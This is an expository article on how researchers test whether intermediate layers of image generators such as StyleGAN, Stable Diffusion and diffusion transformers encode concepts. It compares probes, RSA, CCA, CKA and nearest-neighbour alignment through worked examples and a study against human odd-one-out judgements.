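# Testing whether intermediate layers of generative image models encode interpretable concepts

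## Image generators, their layers, and what it means to encode a concept

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a text prompt or a category label, into a picture. It does this through a long series of layers. Each layer transforms a block of numbers and passes the result on, and only the final result becomes pixels. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between, whose values result from training. Researchers who study these intermediate layers want to know whether the numbers correspond to concepts, meaning properties that people can name and label, such as colour, object category or distance from the viewer, and whether the layers work through such concepts in an order that a person could follow.

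Researchers study these layers partly for practical reasons. A slightly different prompt can produce a dramatically different picture, and *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting text-to-image systems, describes the mechanisms behind this as poorly understood. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) searches the layers for the causes of specific failures, such as colours that leak from one object to another and wrong numbers of objects. Another aim is to control the output. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) edits the internal values of a 12-billion-parameter model, without retraining it, to suppress nudity or to add, remove and change objects and styles.

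Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source generator, was trained on two-dimensional images without depth information, yet it usually produces images of coherent three-dimensional scenes. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) ask the more theoretical question of whether such a model has only learned correlations between pixels and words or builds an internal representation of the scene.

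### Three kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator produces pictures from random vectors, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. After training, the generator produces a picture by itself in one pass. In the traditional design, the random vector enters only at the first layer, and later layers enlarge a small grid of numbers to the size of the picture.

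*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed this with the design now called StyleGAN. Its generator starts from a learned constant, a 4×4 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and eighteen layers bring it up to 1024×1024. A separate eight-layer network first transforms the random vector, and the result sets the "style" at each of the eighteen layers. Each layer normalises each of its channels (a channel is a grid with one number per position) to mean zero and variance one, then rescales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the style. Information about the picture therefore enters at every layer, so a concept that first appears at layer ten need not have been built up in the nine layers before it.

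Diffusion models work differently, and Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, calls them the driving force behind today's best systems. They start from pure noise and remove it gradually. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later work adapts. For training, take an image x₀, draw random noise ε, pick a step t between 1 and 1,000, and mix the two:

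xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The constant ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so xₜ is mostly noise when t is large. The network receives xₜ and t, and training reduces the squared error between its output and the true ε. To generate a picture, we start with pure noise and run the network 1,000 times with the same weights, removing part of the predicted noise each time.

A network's prediction target is the quantity it has to output. Ho and colleagues chose the noise as the target, while other models predict the clean image or a mixture such as ε − x₀. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) train models that differ only in their target and compare what happens inside them.

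Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) first compresses the image with an autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink a picture and restore it. Diffusion then runs on the compressed version, called the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In a typical setup, a 256×256 colour picture becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position.

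For years the denoising network was almost always a U-Net, a design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced in *U-Net* for outlining cells and other structures in microscope images. It has a contracting half, which repeatedly shrinks the grid while adding channels, and an expanding half, which enlarges it again. Skip connections copy the grid from each stage of the contracting half to the stage of matching size in the expanding half, so fine detail can bypass the narrow middle. In Stable Diffusion the grid goes from 64×64 positions with 320 channels, through 32×32 with 640 and 16×16 with 1,280, to a bottleneck of 8×8 with 1,280, and then back out. A layer near the end therefore receives both information that came through the bottleneck and the output of a layer near the start. The prompt enters through cross-attention, an operation that mixes information from the words into each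 position of the grid.

In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and newer text-to-image systems increasingly use transformers too. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. With 2×2 patches, a 32×32 latent gives 256 tokens. In the largest version, DiT-XL/2, each token has 1,152 numbers. The tokens pass through 28 blocks, and the grid of patches stays the same size throughout. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token separately. A final linear layer converts the tokens into the predicted noise.

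Neither part of a block overwrites the tokens. Each adds its output to them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) writes the attention step, in slightly fuller notation, as

h′ = h + α ∘ Attention(norm(h))

where h stands for the current tokens, norm for a rescaling, and α for a set of gates that multiply the result number by number. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting transformers, describes it as the main pathway that carries information across layers, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). FLUX.1, the model that Mazur and colleagues study, has 57 blocks. The first 19 keep image tokens and text tokens in separate streams that interact only through attention, and the remaining 38 process both together.

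### Activations and pooling

An activation is the set of numbers that a layer outputs for one input, treated as a vector. In Stable Diffusion, this vector has 81,920 numbers (8 × 8 × 1,280) at the bottleneck and 1,310,720 (64 × 64 × 320) at the outermost stages.

In a transformer, researchers can also choose between studying the running total after a block and studying the increment that block added. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the increment of block 14 in DiT-XL/2, which is the block's output minus its input. Konovalova and colleagues use the total. The choice matters for claims about where a concept arises, because the total at block 14 includes everything earlier blocks contributed, and a concept found there may have arisen in block 3.

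Researchers commonly collect activations in one of two ways. The first is to record them while the model generates a picture. Generated pictures come without labels, so Chen and colleagues use a separate, ready-made vision model to estimate distances in the finished picture. The second, which Meng and colleagues use, is to add a chosen amount of noise to an existing photograph and run the network on it once. This lets researchers use photographs that people have already labelled, but the network is then processing an image it did not make.

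Many comparisons need one vector per image. The usual solution is to average over positions. If aᵢ is the vector of channels at position i and there are N positions, the pooled vector is

v = (1/N) · (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)

At the bottleneck, this reduces 81,920 numbers to 1,280. A thousand images then give a table of 1,000 rows and 1,280 columns. Similarity measures use this table to compare the layer with an outside description of the same images.

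Average pooling discards where things are, so a dog on the left with hills on the right may give almost the same vector as the mirror image. It also weakens the signal from small objects, because an object that occupies one of 64 positions contributes only a sixty-fourth of the average. Concatenating all positions into one long vector preserves location, but then two pictures of the same dog score as unrelated when the dog is in a different place.

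This constrains the study of distance from the viewer. Pooled vectors can be used to answer questions about whole images, such as whether a picture is a close-up or a landscape, but telling which regions are near and which are far requires the grid. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the grid, make a prediction at every position and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

### Depth, denoising steps and training

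"Early" and "late" in a generator can refer to layers, denoising steps, or training iterations, and the literature is not always clear about which. In DiT-XL/2, for example, one pass goes through 28 blocks. Peebles and Xie evaluate their models with 250 such passes per picture, one for each denoising step, and compare models after 400,000 training iterations, each of which adjusted the weights slightly.

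From here on, "depth" always means a layer's position within a single pass. Computer vision researchers, including Chen and colleagues, use the word for distance from the viewer. A depth profile is the curve obtained by plotting a score for a concept against depth at a fixed denoising step.

The order in which concepts appear across denoising steps is separate from their order across layers. In the standard design, each step passes only the latent, now slightly less noisy, to the next step, and the network starts again from its first layer. So the layout of a scene might settle within the first few steps even if, within each of those steps, it becomes readable only in the deeper layers. The number of steps also varies between models. FLUX.1 dev typically runs for 28 steps and the faster version, schnell, for four, while a GAN has no denoising steps. The same step number can also involve far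 more noise in one model than in another, so Meng and colleagues compare models at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

Training order is the order in which a network learns concepts during training. Researchers can study it by comparing copies of the network saved at different points in training. It is not necessarily related to the order in which the finished network processes an image.

### Four claims a test may support

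Saying that a layer "encodes" distance from the viewer can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that distance is *decodable*, meaning that a simple model can predict it from the layer's activations. To test this, a researcher fits a probe, a small and usually linear model, at a given layer and step and checks its predictions on new images. High accuracy alone is not enough, because a large set of activations can contain many accidental correlations, and distance may already be decodable from the latent before the network processes it. Chen and colleagues therefore run the same test on a copy of the network with random weights and on activations from the autoencoder. They also point out that even a very accurate probe does not show that the representation has any causal role in producing the picture.

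A layer is *organised* by distance if images with similar distances also have similar activations. To test this, researchers compare the activations with a reference structure, an external description of how the images relate. The simplest reference structures come from labels. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a study of language models, builds a table with a 1 for each pair of inputs that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair, then correlates the table with the similarities inside the network. For distance, each entry could be how much the two images differ in the average distance of their contents.

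A concept can be decodable from a layer even if the layer isn't organised by it. Suppose that 1,280 channels vary equally and independently across images, and that exactly one of them follows distance. A linear probe can recover distance perfectly, yet that channel accounts for less than a tenth of a percent of the squared differences between images. A layer that only separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones can also seem to be organised by distance, because outdoor scenes tend to extend further. A convincing test needs images that break this correlation, such as outdoor close-ups and long corridors.

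The third claim is that the model *uses* the concept. Testing this requires changing the activations during generation, with the prompt and starting noise kept the same, and checking how the picture changes. For distance, the researcher would alter the activations so that they indicate a different arrangement of near and far, let the generation finish, and measure distance in the new picture with an independent tool. The arrangement should shift as intended while the objects and style stay roughly the same, and a random change of equal size should not have the same effect. Even then, the edit may push the activations to values that never occur in ordinary generation, so the result may not show how the model normally works. This matters much more for the debate about internal scene representations than for image editing.

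Finally, concepts may be *ordered*, meaning that the network computes them in sequence from earlier to later layers. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that diffusion models repeat the standard steps of computer graphics, where a program might set up a scene's geometry before its lighting. Testing this requires scoring at least two concepts, such as distance and lighting, at every layer. If the score for distance peaks at block 10 and the score for lighting at block 20, that is fairly weak evidence that the network computes distance first, because one concept may be harder to read out than the other.

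Better evidence would show that the encoding of lighting depends on the encoding of distance. Changing distance at block 10 should change what block 20 encodes about lighting, but changing lighting at block 10 should have little effect on distance at block 20. Skip connections complicate even this test in a U-Net, because they let information from the contracting half reach a late layer without passing through the layers in between.

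## How RSA, CCA and CKA compare a layer with a reference

Testing whether a concept organises a layer requires measuring how well the layer's activations agree with an outside description of the same images. Klabunde and colleagues catalogued over thirty such measures in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). The most common ones can produce very different scores for the same layer, mainly because they give different weight to concepts that account for little of the layer's variation.

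RSA, CCA and CKA all start from a table X of the layer's activations, usually pooled, with n images as rows and p channels as columns. The reference is either a second table Y, with the same rows and one column per labelled property, or a matrix of dissimilarities between every pair of images. Every column of X and Y has had its mean subtracted.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a layer processes four images: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Let colour a be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape b be +1 for circles and −1 for squares. The layer has two channels and outputs (3a, b), so the red circle gives (3, 1) and the blue square gives (−3, −1). Both concepts can be read exactly from this output, but colour accounts for 90% of its variance and shape for 10%.

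### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to one another. A point in a brain scan has no obvious counterpart among the units of a model, so RSA compares distances between images instead of matching units. Any two systems that process the same images have such distances.

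The procedure has three steps. First, compute the dissimilarity between the activations xᵢ and xⱼ of every pair of images, for example the squared Euclidean distance

dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

The second step is to do the same for the reference. The third is to list the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of each matrix, one for each pair of images, and correlate the two lists. With a thousand images, each list has 499,500 entries.

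The four example images form six pairs. In the layer, the squared distance is 4 between images that differ only in shape, 36 between images that differ only in colour, and 40 between images that differ in both. A colour reference assigns 0 to pairs of the same colour and 1 to the others, and its Pearson correlation with the layer's squared distances is 0.995. The correlation for the equivalent shape reference is −0.41, even though the layer encodes shape without error. It is negative because pairs with the same shape have a squared distance of 36, while pairs with different shapes average only 22, since half of them share a colour. Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances, is 0.87 for colour and 0 for shape.

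The minus sign comes from using a small set, in which no two images match on both properties. With ten images of each kind, the Pearson score for shape is 0.08, and it approaches 0.11 as the set grows. It stays low because colour still dominates the distances.

The score depends on the choice of correlation. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) recommend a rank correlation when the reference predicts only an order, such as "images of the same category are closer together". They advise against the standard Spearman coefficient because it favours references with many tied values, and label references consist almost entirely of ties. They instead recommend ρₐ, the average Spearman correlation over all random ways of breaking the ties. In the example, using ρₐ lowers the score for colour from 0.87 to 0.69. This is also the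 highest ρₐ any layer could reach against this reference, so a score should be compared with the maximum possible for its reference, not with 1.

RSA's results also depend on the choice of distance. RSA originally used the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two activation vectors across channels. This distance ignores the overall strength of each activation. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that two images that barely activate a layer can therefore seem far apart, because only noise remains after rescaling.

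Noise also inflates Euclidean distances, since random differences between two vectors add to the squared distance and do not cancel. Neuroscientists correct for this by measuring the response to each stimulus twice and multiplying the difference found in one measurement by the difference found in the other:

dᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ) · (x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ)

The noise in the two measurements is independent, so its contribution averages to zero. The same method should work for diffusion models that receive photographs with added noise, since researchers could run each photograph twice with different noise draws. Some of the resulting dissimilarities will be negative, and removing them would bring the bias back.

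The half-million image pairs are not independent observations, because each image appears in 999 of them. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. Researchers resample whole images and recompute the score each time to estimate how much it would vary with a different selection of images.

### Building the reference

Category labels can only mark a pair as matching or not matching, but ordered properties allow graded dissimilarities. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, a study of human vision, used 256 patterns that varied in contrast, colour, spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is) and orientation. A pattern with contrast 0.9 had dissimilarity 1 to a pattern with contrast 0.7, 2 to one with 0.5 and 3 to one with 0.3. Orientation needed a different scheme because it is circular. A line at 22.5 degrees is 45 degrees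 away from both a line at 67.5 degrees and one at 157.5 degrees. When the reference is a table of variables, the sine and cosine of an angle can represent this circularity.

The patterns in that study covered the combinations of the four properties evenly, so the four references were almost uncorrelated (r between −0.007 and −0.008). A researcher can therefore attribute a score to contrast and not to colour. The correlations are slightly negative because, as in the four-image example, no two patterns match on every property. Sets of photographs are rarely this balanced, so references for distance, indoor setting and object category will usually be correlated.

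An attribute vector describes each image by several properties at once, such as average hue, number of objects and average distance from the viewer. The vectors can form the table Y directly, or the distances between them can form a dissimilarity matrix. Either way, someone has to decide how much each property counts. If distance is in centimetres and the number of objects runs from one to five, distance will swamp everything else, so researchers usually standardise each column first. They can also let the data decide. Squared distances add up across properties, so a weighted reference is simply

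D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_m D_m

with one matrix for each property and no negative weights. Fitting the weights makes the reference flexible, so the test has to use images that played no part in the fitting.

A category tree can represent a dog as more similar to a cat than to a truck. One way to measure this is to count the steps between categories in the tree. If dogs and cats sit under "animal" and trucks sit under "vehicle", a dog is two steps from a cat (up to "animal" and down again) and four from a truck. A table can hold the same information, with one row per image, one column for every node below the root, and a 1 wherever an image belongs to that node. The squared distance between two rows then equals the number of steps. The tree is a hypothesis about how the layer organizes categories. A layer may group animals by habitat, or put toy trucks with dolls, and so score poorly even if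 the tree is sensible.

Researchers who use human judgements don't have to choose a taxonomy. In an odd-one-out task, participants see three images and pick the one that fits least, and researchers count how often people separate each pair. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 1,854 images form about 1.7 million pairs and over a billion triplets. Researchers therefore fit a model that gives each image coordinates on a modest number of dimensions and predicts people's choices from them. The model also estimates similarity for pairs that nobody judged, and its dimensions often have a recognisable meaning.

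In a multi-arrangement task, participants instead move images around a screen so that similar ones lie close together. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* compares neural networks with such judgements, using the Spearman correlation between the upper triangles of the two matrices. Participants in such tasks were told to form semantically meaningful clusters, so a reference built from their arrangements will reflect what objects are more than lighting or layout, and a layer that encodes layout well may score badly on it.

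The last kind of reference is another model's activations, which are easy to obtain for any number of images. Agreement with them shows that the two models group images alike, but it doesn't identify a concept that explains why.

### Canonical correlation analysis and its link with probes

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the layer's channels and a weighted sum of the reference variables that correlate as strongly as possible:

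ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

It then finds a second pair of sums with the highest remaining correlation, under the condition that each is uncorrelated with its predecessor, and continues until the smaller table has no directions left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to compute all of these at once. Write Σ_XX and Σ_YY for the covariance matrices of the two tables and Σ_XY for the covariances between them. The correlations are the singular values of

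Σ_XX^(−1/2) · Σ_XY · Σ_YY^(−1/2)

The outer factors rescale each table to vary equally in every direction. This removes all information about which directions varied most. Papers usually report the mean correlation or the mean squared correlation.

In the example, one third of the first channel reproduces colour and the second channel reproduces shape. CCA therefore gives 1 for each.

When the reference is a single variable y, there is nothing to combine on that side, and CCA only has to find the w for which Xw correlates best with y. Ordinary linear regression finds the same w (up to scale), because the prediction with the smallest squared error is also the linear prediction with the highest correlation. The squared canonical correlation is therefore the regression's R², the share of the variance in y that it explains:

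ρ² = R² = yᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy / yᵀy

CCA against one concept is a linear probe scored on the same images it was trained on. It provides evidence that the concept can be decoded from the layer, but not that the concept organises the layer, although papers often present CCA alongside measures of geometry.

When Y holds one-hot category labels, CCA finds the same directions as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for building classifiers. One-hot labels give Y one column per category, and each image has a 1 in the column of its own category and 0s elsewhere. For a given w, the best prediction of Xw from the labels is the average of Xw within each category. The squared canonical correlation, ρ², is therefore the variance between category averages divided by the total variance of Xw. Linear discriminant analysis maximises the variance between categories divided by the variance within them.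 That ratio equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which rises with ρ², so the same w maximises both. With K categories there are at most K − 1 such directions.

If the reference Y has many columns, for example 50 attributes, the strongest correlation may belong to an unnamed mixture such as "red, plus a bit of furry, minus outdoors". Averaging all the correlations also hides which attributes produced the result. For questions about particular concepts, testing each attribute separately is usually clearer.

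Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of directions with little variance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first uses principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variance. It keeps just enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and runs CCA on those. The choice of threshold can determine the score. In the example layer, shape scores 1 with a 99% threshold, which keeps both directions, but 0 with a 90% threshold, which keeps only colour.

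Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but replaces the plain average of the correlations with a weighted one. Morcos and colleagues developed it after they noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had stopped improving, which suggested that those directions were noise. Write hᵢ for the values of the i-th weighted sum across the images and zⱼ for the values of channel j. Then

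PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A direction thus counts for more if it accounts for more of the layer's activity. The weights come from only one of the two tables, so swapping them can change the score. On artificial data with a known amount of shared structure, the weighted average stayed much more stable than the plain one as the share of noise directions grew. For a single concept, however, the weighting does nothing. There is only one correlation to average, and PWCCA gives the same answer as CCA.

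### Centered kernel alignment

Like RSA, CKA compares relations between images. Its most common version, linear CKA, measures the similarity of two images by the dot product of their activations and then asks how closely the layer's table of similarities, XXᵀ, matches the reference's table, YYᵀ. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the score needs no table of image pairs at all, because it equals

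CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For colour in the example, YᵀX is (12, 0), XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, and YᵀY is 4. The score is 144/(36.2 × 4), or 0.99. For shape, YᵀX is (0, 4) and the score is 16/(36.2 × 4), or 0.11.

The relation to CCA becomes clear if we split the layer into its principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and let cᵢ be the correlation between component i and a single concept. Then

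R² = Σ cᵢ²

CKA = Σ λᵢcᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²)

Both formulas add up the same squared correlations. Regression, and therefore CCA, counts every component equally, whereas CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the component's variance. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,280 equally variable channels, one of which follows distance from the viewer, the layer's R² for distance is 1 and its CKA is 1/√1280, or 0.028.

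The second formula also implies that a single concept can score at most λ₁/√(Σ λᵢ²), where λ₁ is the largest variance. In the layer with 1,280 equal channels, this maximum is 0.028. In a depth profile, a concept's CKA can therefore fall from one block to the next just because the later block spreads its variance over more directions, even if the concept is equally readable in both. Plotting the maximum next to the score would show when this happens.

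Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give another link between CKA and probes. In their analysis, each image gets a random target value, a linear decoder is fitted to these targets from each of the two representations, and the two sets of predictions are compared. Their agreement, averaged over random targets and suitably normalised, equals linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if it penalises large outputs. Mixing the two penalties gives measures between CCA and CKA. A high CKA between a generator and another vision model therefore means that typical linear decoders fitted to the two would give similar predictions, but it doesn't guarantee this for any particular concept, especially one that varies little.

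RSA and CKA come from different research communities, and Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that they are nearly the same method. RSA gives exactly the linear CKA score under three conditions: the dissimilarities are squared Euclidean distances, both matrices are centred so that every row and column sums to zero, and cosine similarity replaces the usual correlation. The proof is short. If K = XXᵀ, the squared distance between images i and j is

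Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred K. The factor of −2 appears in both matrices and cancels. No such equivalence is known for RSA with rank correlations, which Williams does not cover because it is hard to analyse.

In the example, cosine similarity between the raw distance matrices gives 0.58 for shape, and centring the matrices lowers this to 0.11, the CKA score. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives a case with three points in a plane where CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest uncentred score possible for three such points. Shape in our four-image layer has now scored −0.41, 0, 0.11, 0.58 and 1, depending on the method, so a statement such as "the layer's similarity to shape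 is 0.5" means little without a full description of how the score was calculated.

### Nearest-neighbour alignment

CKA includes every pair of images, and most pairs in a large collection have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They introduced CKNNA, which keeps only pairs that are close in both representations. Write K̄ᵢⱼ and L̄ᵢⱼ for the centred similarities of images i and j in the layer and the reference. The central quantity is

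A(K, L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j) · K̄ᵢⱼ · L̄ᵢⱼ

where α(i, j) is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both representations, and 0 otherwise. The score is

CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L))

CKNNA becomes CKA when k is large enough to include every image. With k = 1 in the example, each image's nearest neighbour in the layer is the other image of the same colour, so CKNNA is 1 for colour and 0 for shape.

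Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, apply the measure to diffusion transformers, with k = 10 and 10,000 images. The measure therefore relates each image to at most ten of the 9,999 others. A high score means that an image tends to have the same nearest neighbours in both representations. It doesn't show whether the two representations arrange broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, in the same way.

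CKNNA suits references that come from another model better than it suits labels. If a category contains 50 images, a label reference places them all at the same distance from each other, so there is no principled way to choose ten neighbours. Comparing CKNNA values across papers is also risky. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) points out that CKNNA requires two separate choices, a distance for finding neighbours and a similarity for computing the score. It also writes the formula with only the shared neighbours in the denominator, whereas the original denominator uses each representation's similarity with itself over all of its own neighbours. Only the original formula therefore lowers the score when two representations share few neighbours.

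### Which changes to a layer leave the scores alone

Rotating a layer's activations mixes the channels but keeps all distances between images. Rescaling one channel changes those distances but leaves the information in the layer intact. The following account of how such changes affect RSA, CCA and CKA is based partly on an analysis by Kornblith and colleagues.

| Measure | Rotating the activations | Scaling all channels equally | Scaling one channel |
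|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| SVCCA | no effect | no effect | can change the score, if different components pass the threshold |
| PWCCA, weights from the layer | can change the score | no effect | can change the score |
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| RSA, correlation distance | can change the score | no effect | can change the score |
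| CKNNA, dot products | no effect | no effect | can change the score |

The CCA score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, including ones that stretch and mix channels at the same time. If RSA uses a rank correlation, its score doesn't change as long as the order of the distances is preserved.

The argument for ignoring scale, as CCA does, is that the next layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so tripling a channel and dividing the matching weights by three leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale affects training, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along directions with high variance. Networks trained from different random starting points also end up with similar high-variance directions, which would be surprising if scale meant nothing.

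They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting points, then tested whether each measure matched a layer in one copy to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the CCA variants did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. All the measures worked reasonably well on transformers, whose layers are equally wide. These results are good evidence that CKA can match corresponding layers, but weaker evidence that it can detect concepts, because a measure can match layers accurately by their dominant directions and still miss a concept encoded in a minor one.

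Sensitivity to scale can also mislead, because a channel with values a hundred times larger than the rest will almost entirely determine CKA and Euclidean RSA, whatever it encodes. A common response is to standardise every channel first. In the example, this turns (3a, b) into (a, b), and CKA becomes 0.71 for both concepts. Which of 0.11 and 0.71 is the better score for shape depends on whether the threefold difference in scale matters to the rest of the network, which similarity scores cannot measure.

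### Why CCA needs so many images

Suppose a layer has 1,280 channels, a researcher has 1,854 images, and the "concept" is a list of random numbers. With 1,280 adjustable weights, a regression can fit a good deal of this noise. Once the mean is removed, the concept is a random direction in a space of n − 1 = 1,853 dimensions, and the channels span 1,280 of them. On average, the share of the concept that falls within that span is

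E[R²] = p/(n − 1) = 1280/1853 ≈ 0.69

That corresponds to a canonical correlation of about 0.83 for a concept unrelated to the layer. Nearly all random concepts would have an R² between 0.66 and 0.72, so an R² of 0.7 on the fitted images is not evidence that the layer encodes a concept.

The problem is worse when both layers are wide. If two completely unrelated layers each have 1,280 channels, their spans must overlap in at least 1,280 + 1,280 − 1,853 = 707 dimensions, so at least 707 of the canonical correlations will be exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that is invariant to linear transformations, as CCA is, gives the same score to every layer with at least as many independent channels as there are images. Without pooling, the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion has 81,920 numbers per image, so CCA would need more than 81,920 images to tell such layers apart.

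One remedy is to reduce the layer to fewer dimensions. With 50 principal components, the expected R² for noise falls to 50/1853, or 0.027, but concepts with little variance may disappear, as shape did at the 90% threshold. Another remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights so that the fit cannot use tiny chance correlations. This makes CCA more like CKA and so partly restores the preference for high-variance directions. The most direct remedy is to find the weights with one set of images and compute the correlation on another. Noise fitted in the first set will not recur in the second, so the expected score for a random concept drops to around zero. Held-out images do not improve the fit, though, so with few images a real but faint concept can still go undetected.

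RSA and CKA fit no weights, but they have chance levels too. In the same setting, if the channels are independent noise with equal variance, CKA is only about 0.015 between a layer and a random concept, but about 0.41 between two unrelated layers of 1,280 such channels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows roughly with the number of channels divided by the number of images, so wider layers look more similar by chance. For the simple share of common nearest neighbours, the baseline is only k/(n − 1) with k neighbours and n images, or about 0.001 with ten neighbours and 10,000 images.

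Gröger and colleagues' remedy works with any measure. They shuffle the rows of the reference so that each image gets another image's description, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The shuffled scores show the range that chance alone produces with these tables. They set a threshold near the top of that range, assign 0 to any real score below it, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1.

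The same approach corrects for searching across depth. A researcher who computes a score at all 28 blocks of DiT-XL/2 and reports the highest has 28 chances of getting a high score by luck. The researcher can instead shuffle the images repeatedly, recompute the scores at all blocks each time, and compare the reported score with the highest score from each shuffle. Shuffling only tests whether there is any relationship at all, so a layer that only separates indoor from outdoor scenes would still pass a test for distance.

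## Comparing image generators with human judgements and other models

*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct test of whether an image generator's layers group pictures the way people do. The layers agreed with people more often than chance, but even the best ones scored only about a third of the way from chance to the highest possible score. Later work mostly replaced human judgements with the features of other neural networks or with brain recordings, which are harder to interpret in terms of concepts.

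### Odd-one-out judgements

The test used human judgements from THINGS, a dataset with 1,854 photographs of different types of object and 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. Linhardt and colleagues added a set amount of noise to each photograph's latent, ran the U-Net on it once without a prompt, and averaged each block's output over positions. For any three photographs, they found the pair whose averaged outputs had the highest cosine similarity and took the remaining photograph as the block's odd one out. The score is the share of triplets in which this photograph matches the participant's choice. Guessing gives 33.3%, and because people disagree, even a perfect model could reach only about 67.2%.

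The best layer scored 45.3% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43.3% in version 2.1, and 45.5% in Stable Diffusion Turbo, a faster model derived from version 2. These scores are 30% to 36% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Vision models trained without labels on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, score roughly the same, although Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images.

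A layer can encode the information people used and still get a low score. In the earlier four-image example, the layer outputs (3a, b). The cosine similarity is 0.8 between the red circle and the red square, −0.8 between the red circle and the blue circle, and −1 between the red square and the blue circle. The layer's odd one out is therefore the blue circle, and colour decides every other triplet too. If people grouped the images by shape, this layer would score 0% even though it encodes shape perfectly.

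Linhardt and colleagues therefore repeated the test after applying an affine transform, which replaces each activation r with Wr + b. They separately fitted W and b for each block to the human choices, with a penalty on large weights and three-fold cross-validation. In the four-image example, a W that multiplied the shape channel by more than three would switch every answer from colour to shape.

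The transform raised the scores substantially but left the pattern across blocks unchanged. The transformed layers scored only slightly higher than models trained on much less data and given a similar transform, and they still scored lower than models trained on pairs of images and captions. The transformed scores are better evidence of what can be decoded from a layer than of how the layer is organised, because the transform's matrix, W, can enlarge directions that hardly affect the layer's own distances. At the bottleneck, which has 1,280 channels, W has about 1.6 million entries.

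Agreement was highest at the second up-sampling block, in the expanding half of the U-Net. Earlier studies of diffusion models that generate without prompts had found the most semantic information in the bottleneck layer. Linhardt and colleagues speculate that Stable Diffusion differs because its training images are so diverse. The contrast is weaker in version 1.5, where the bottleneck scored almost as high as the best block.

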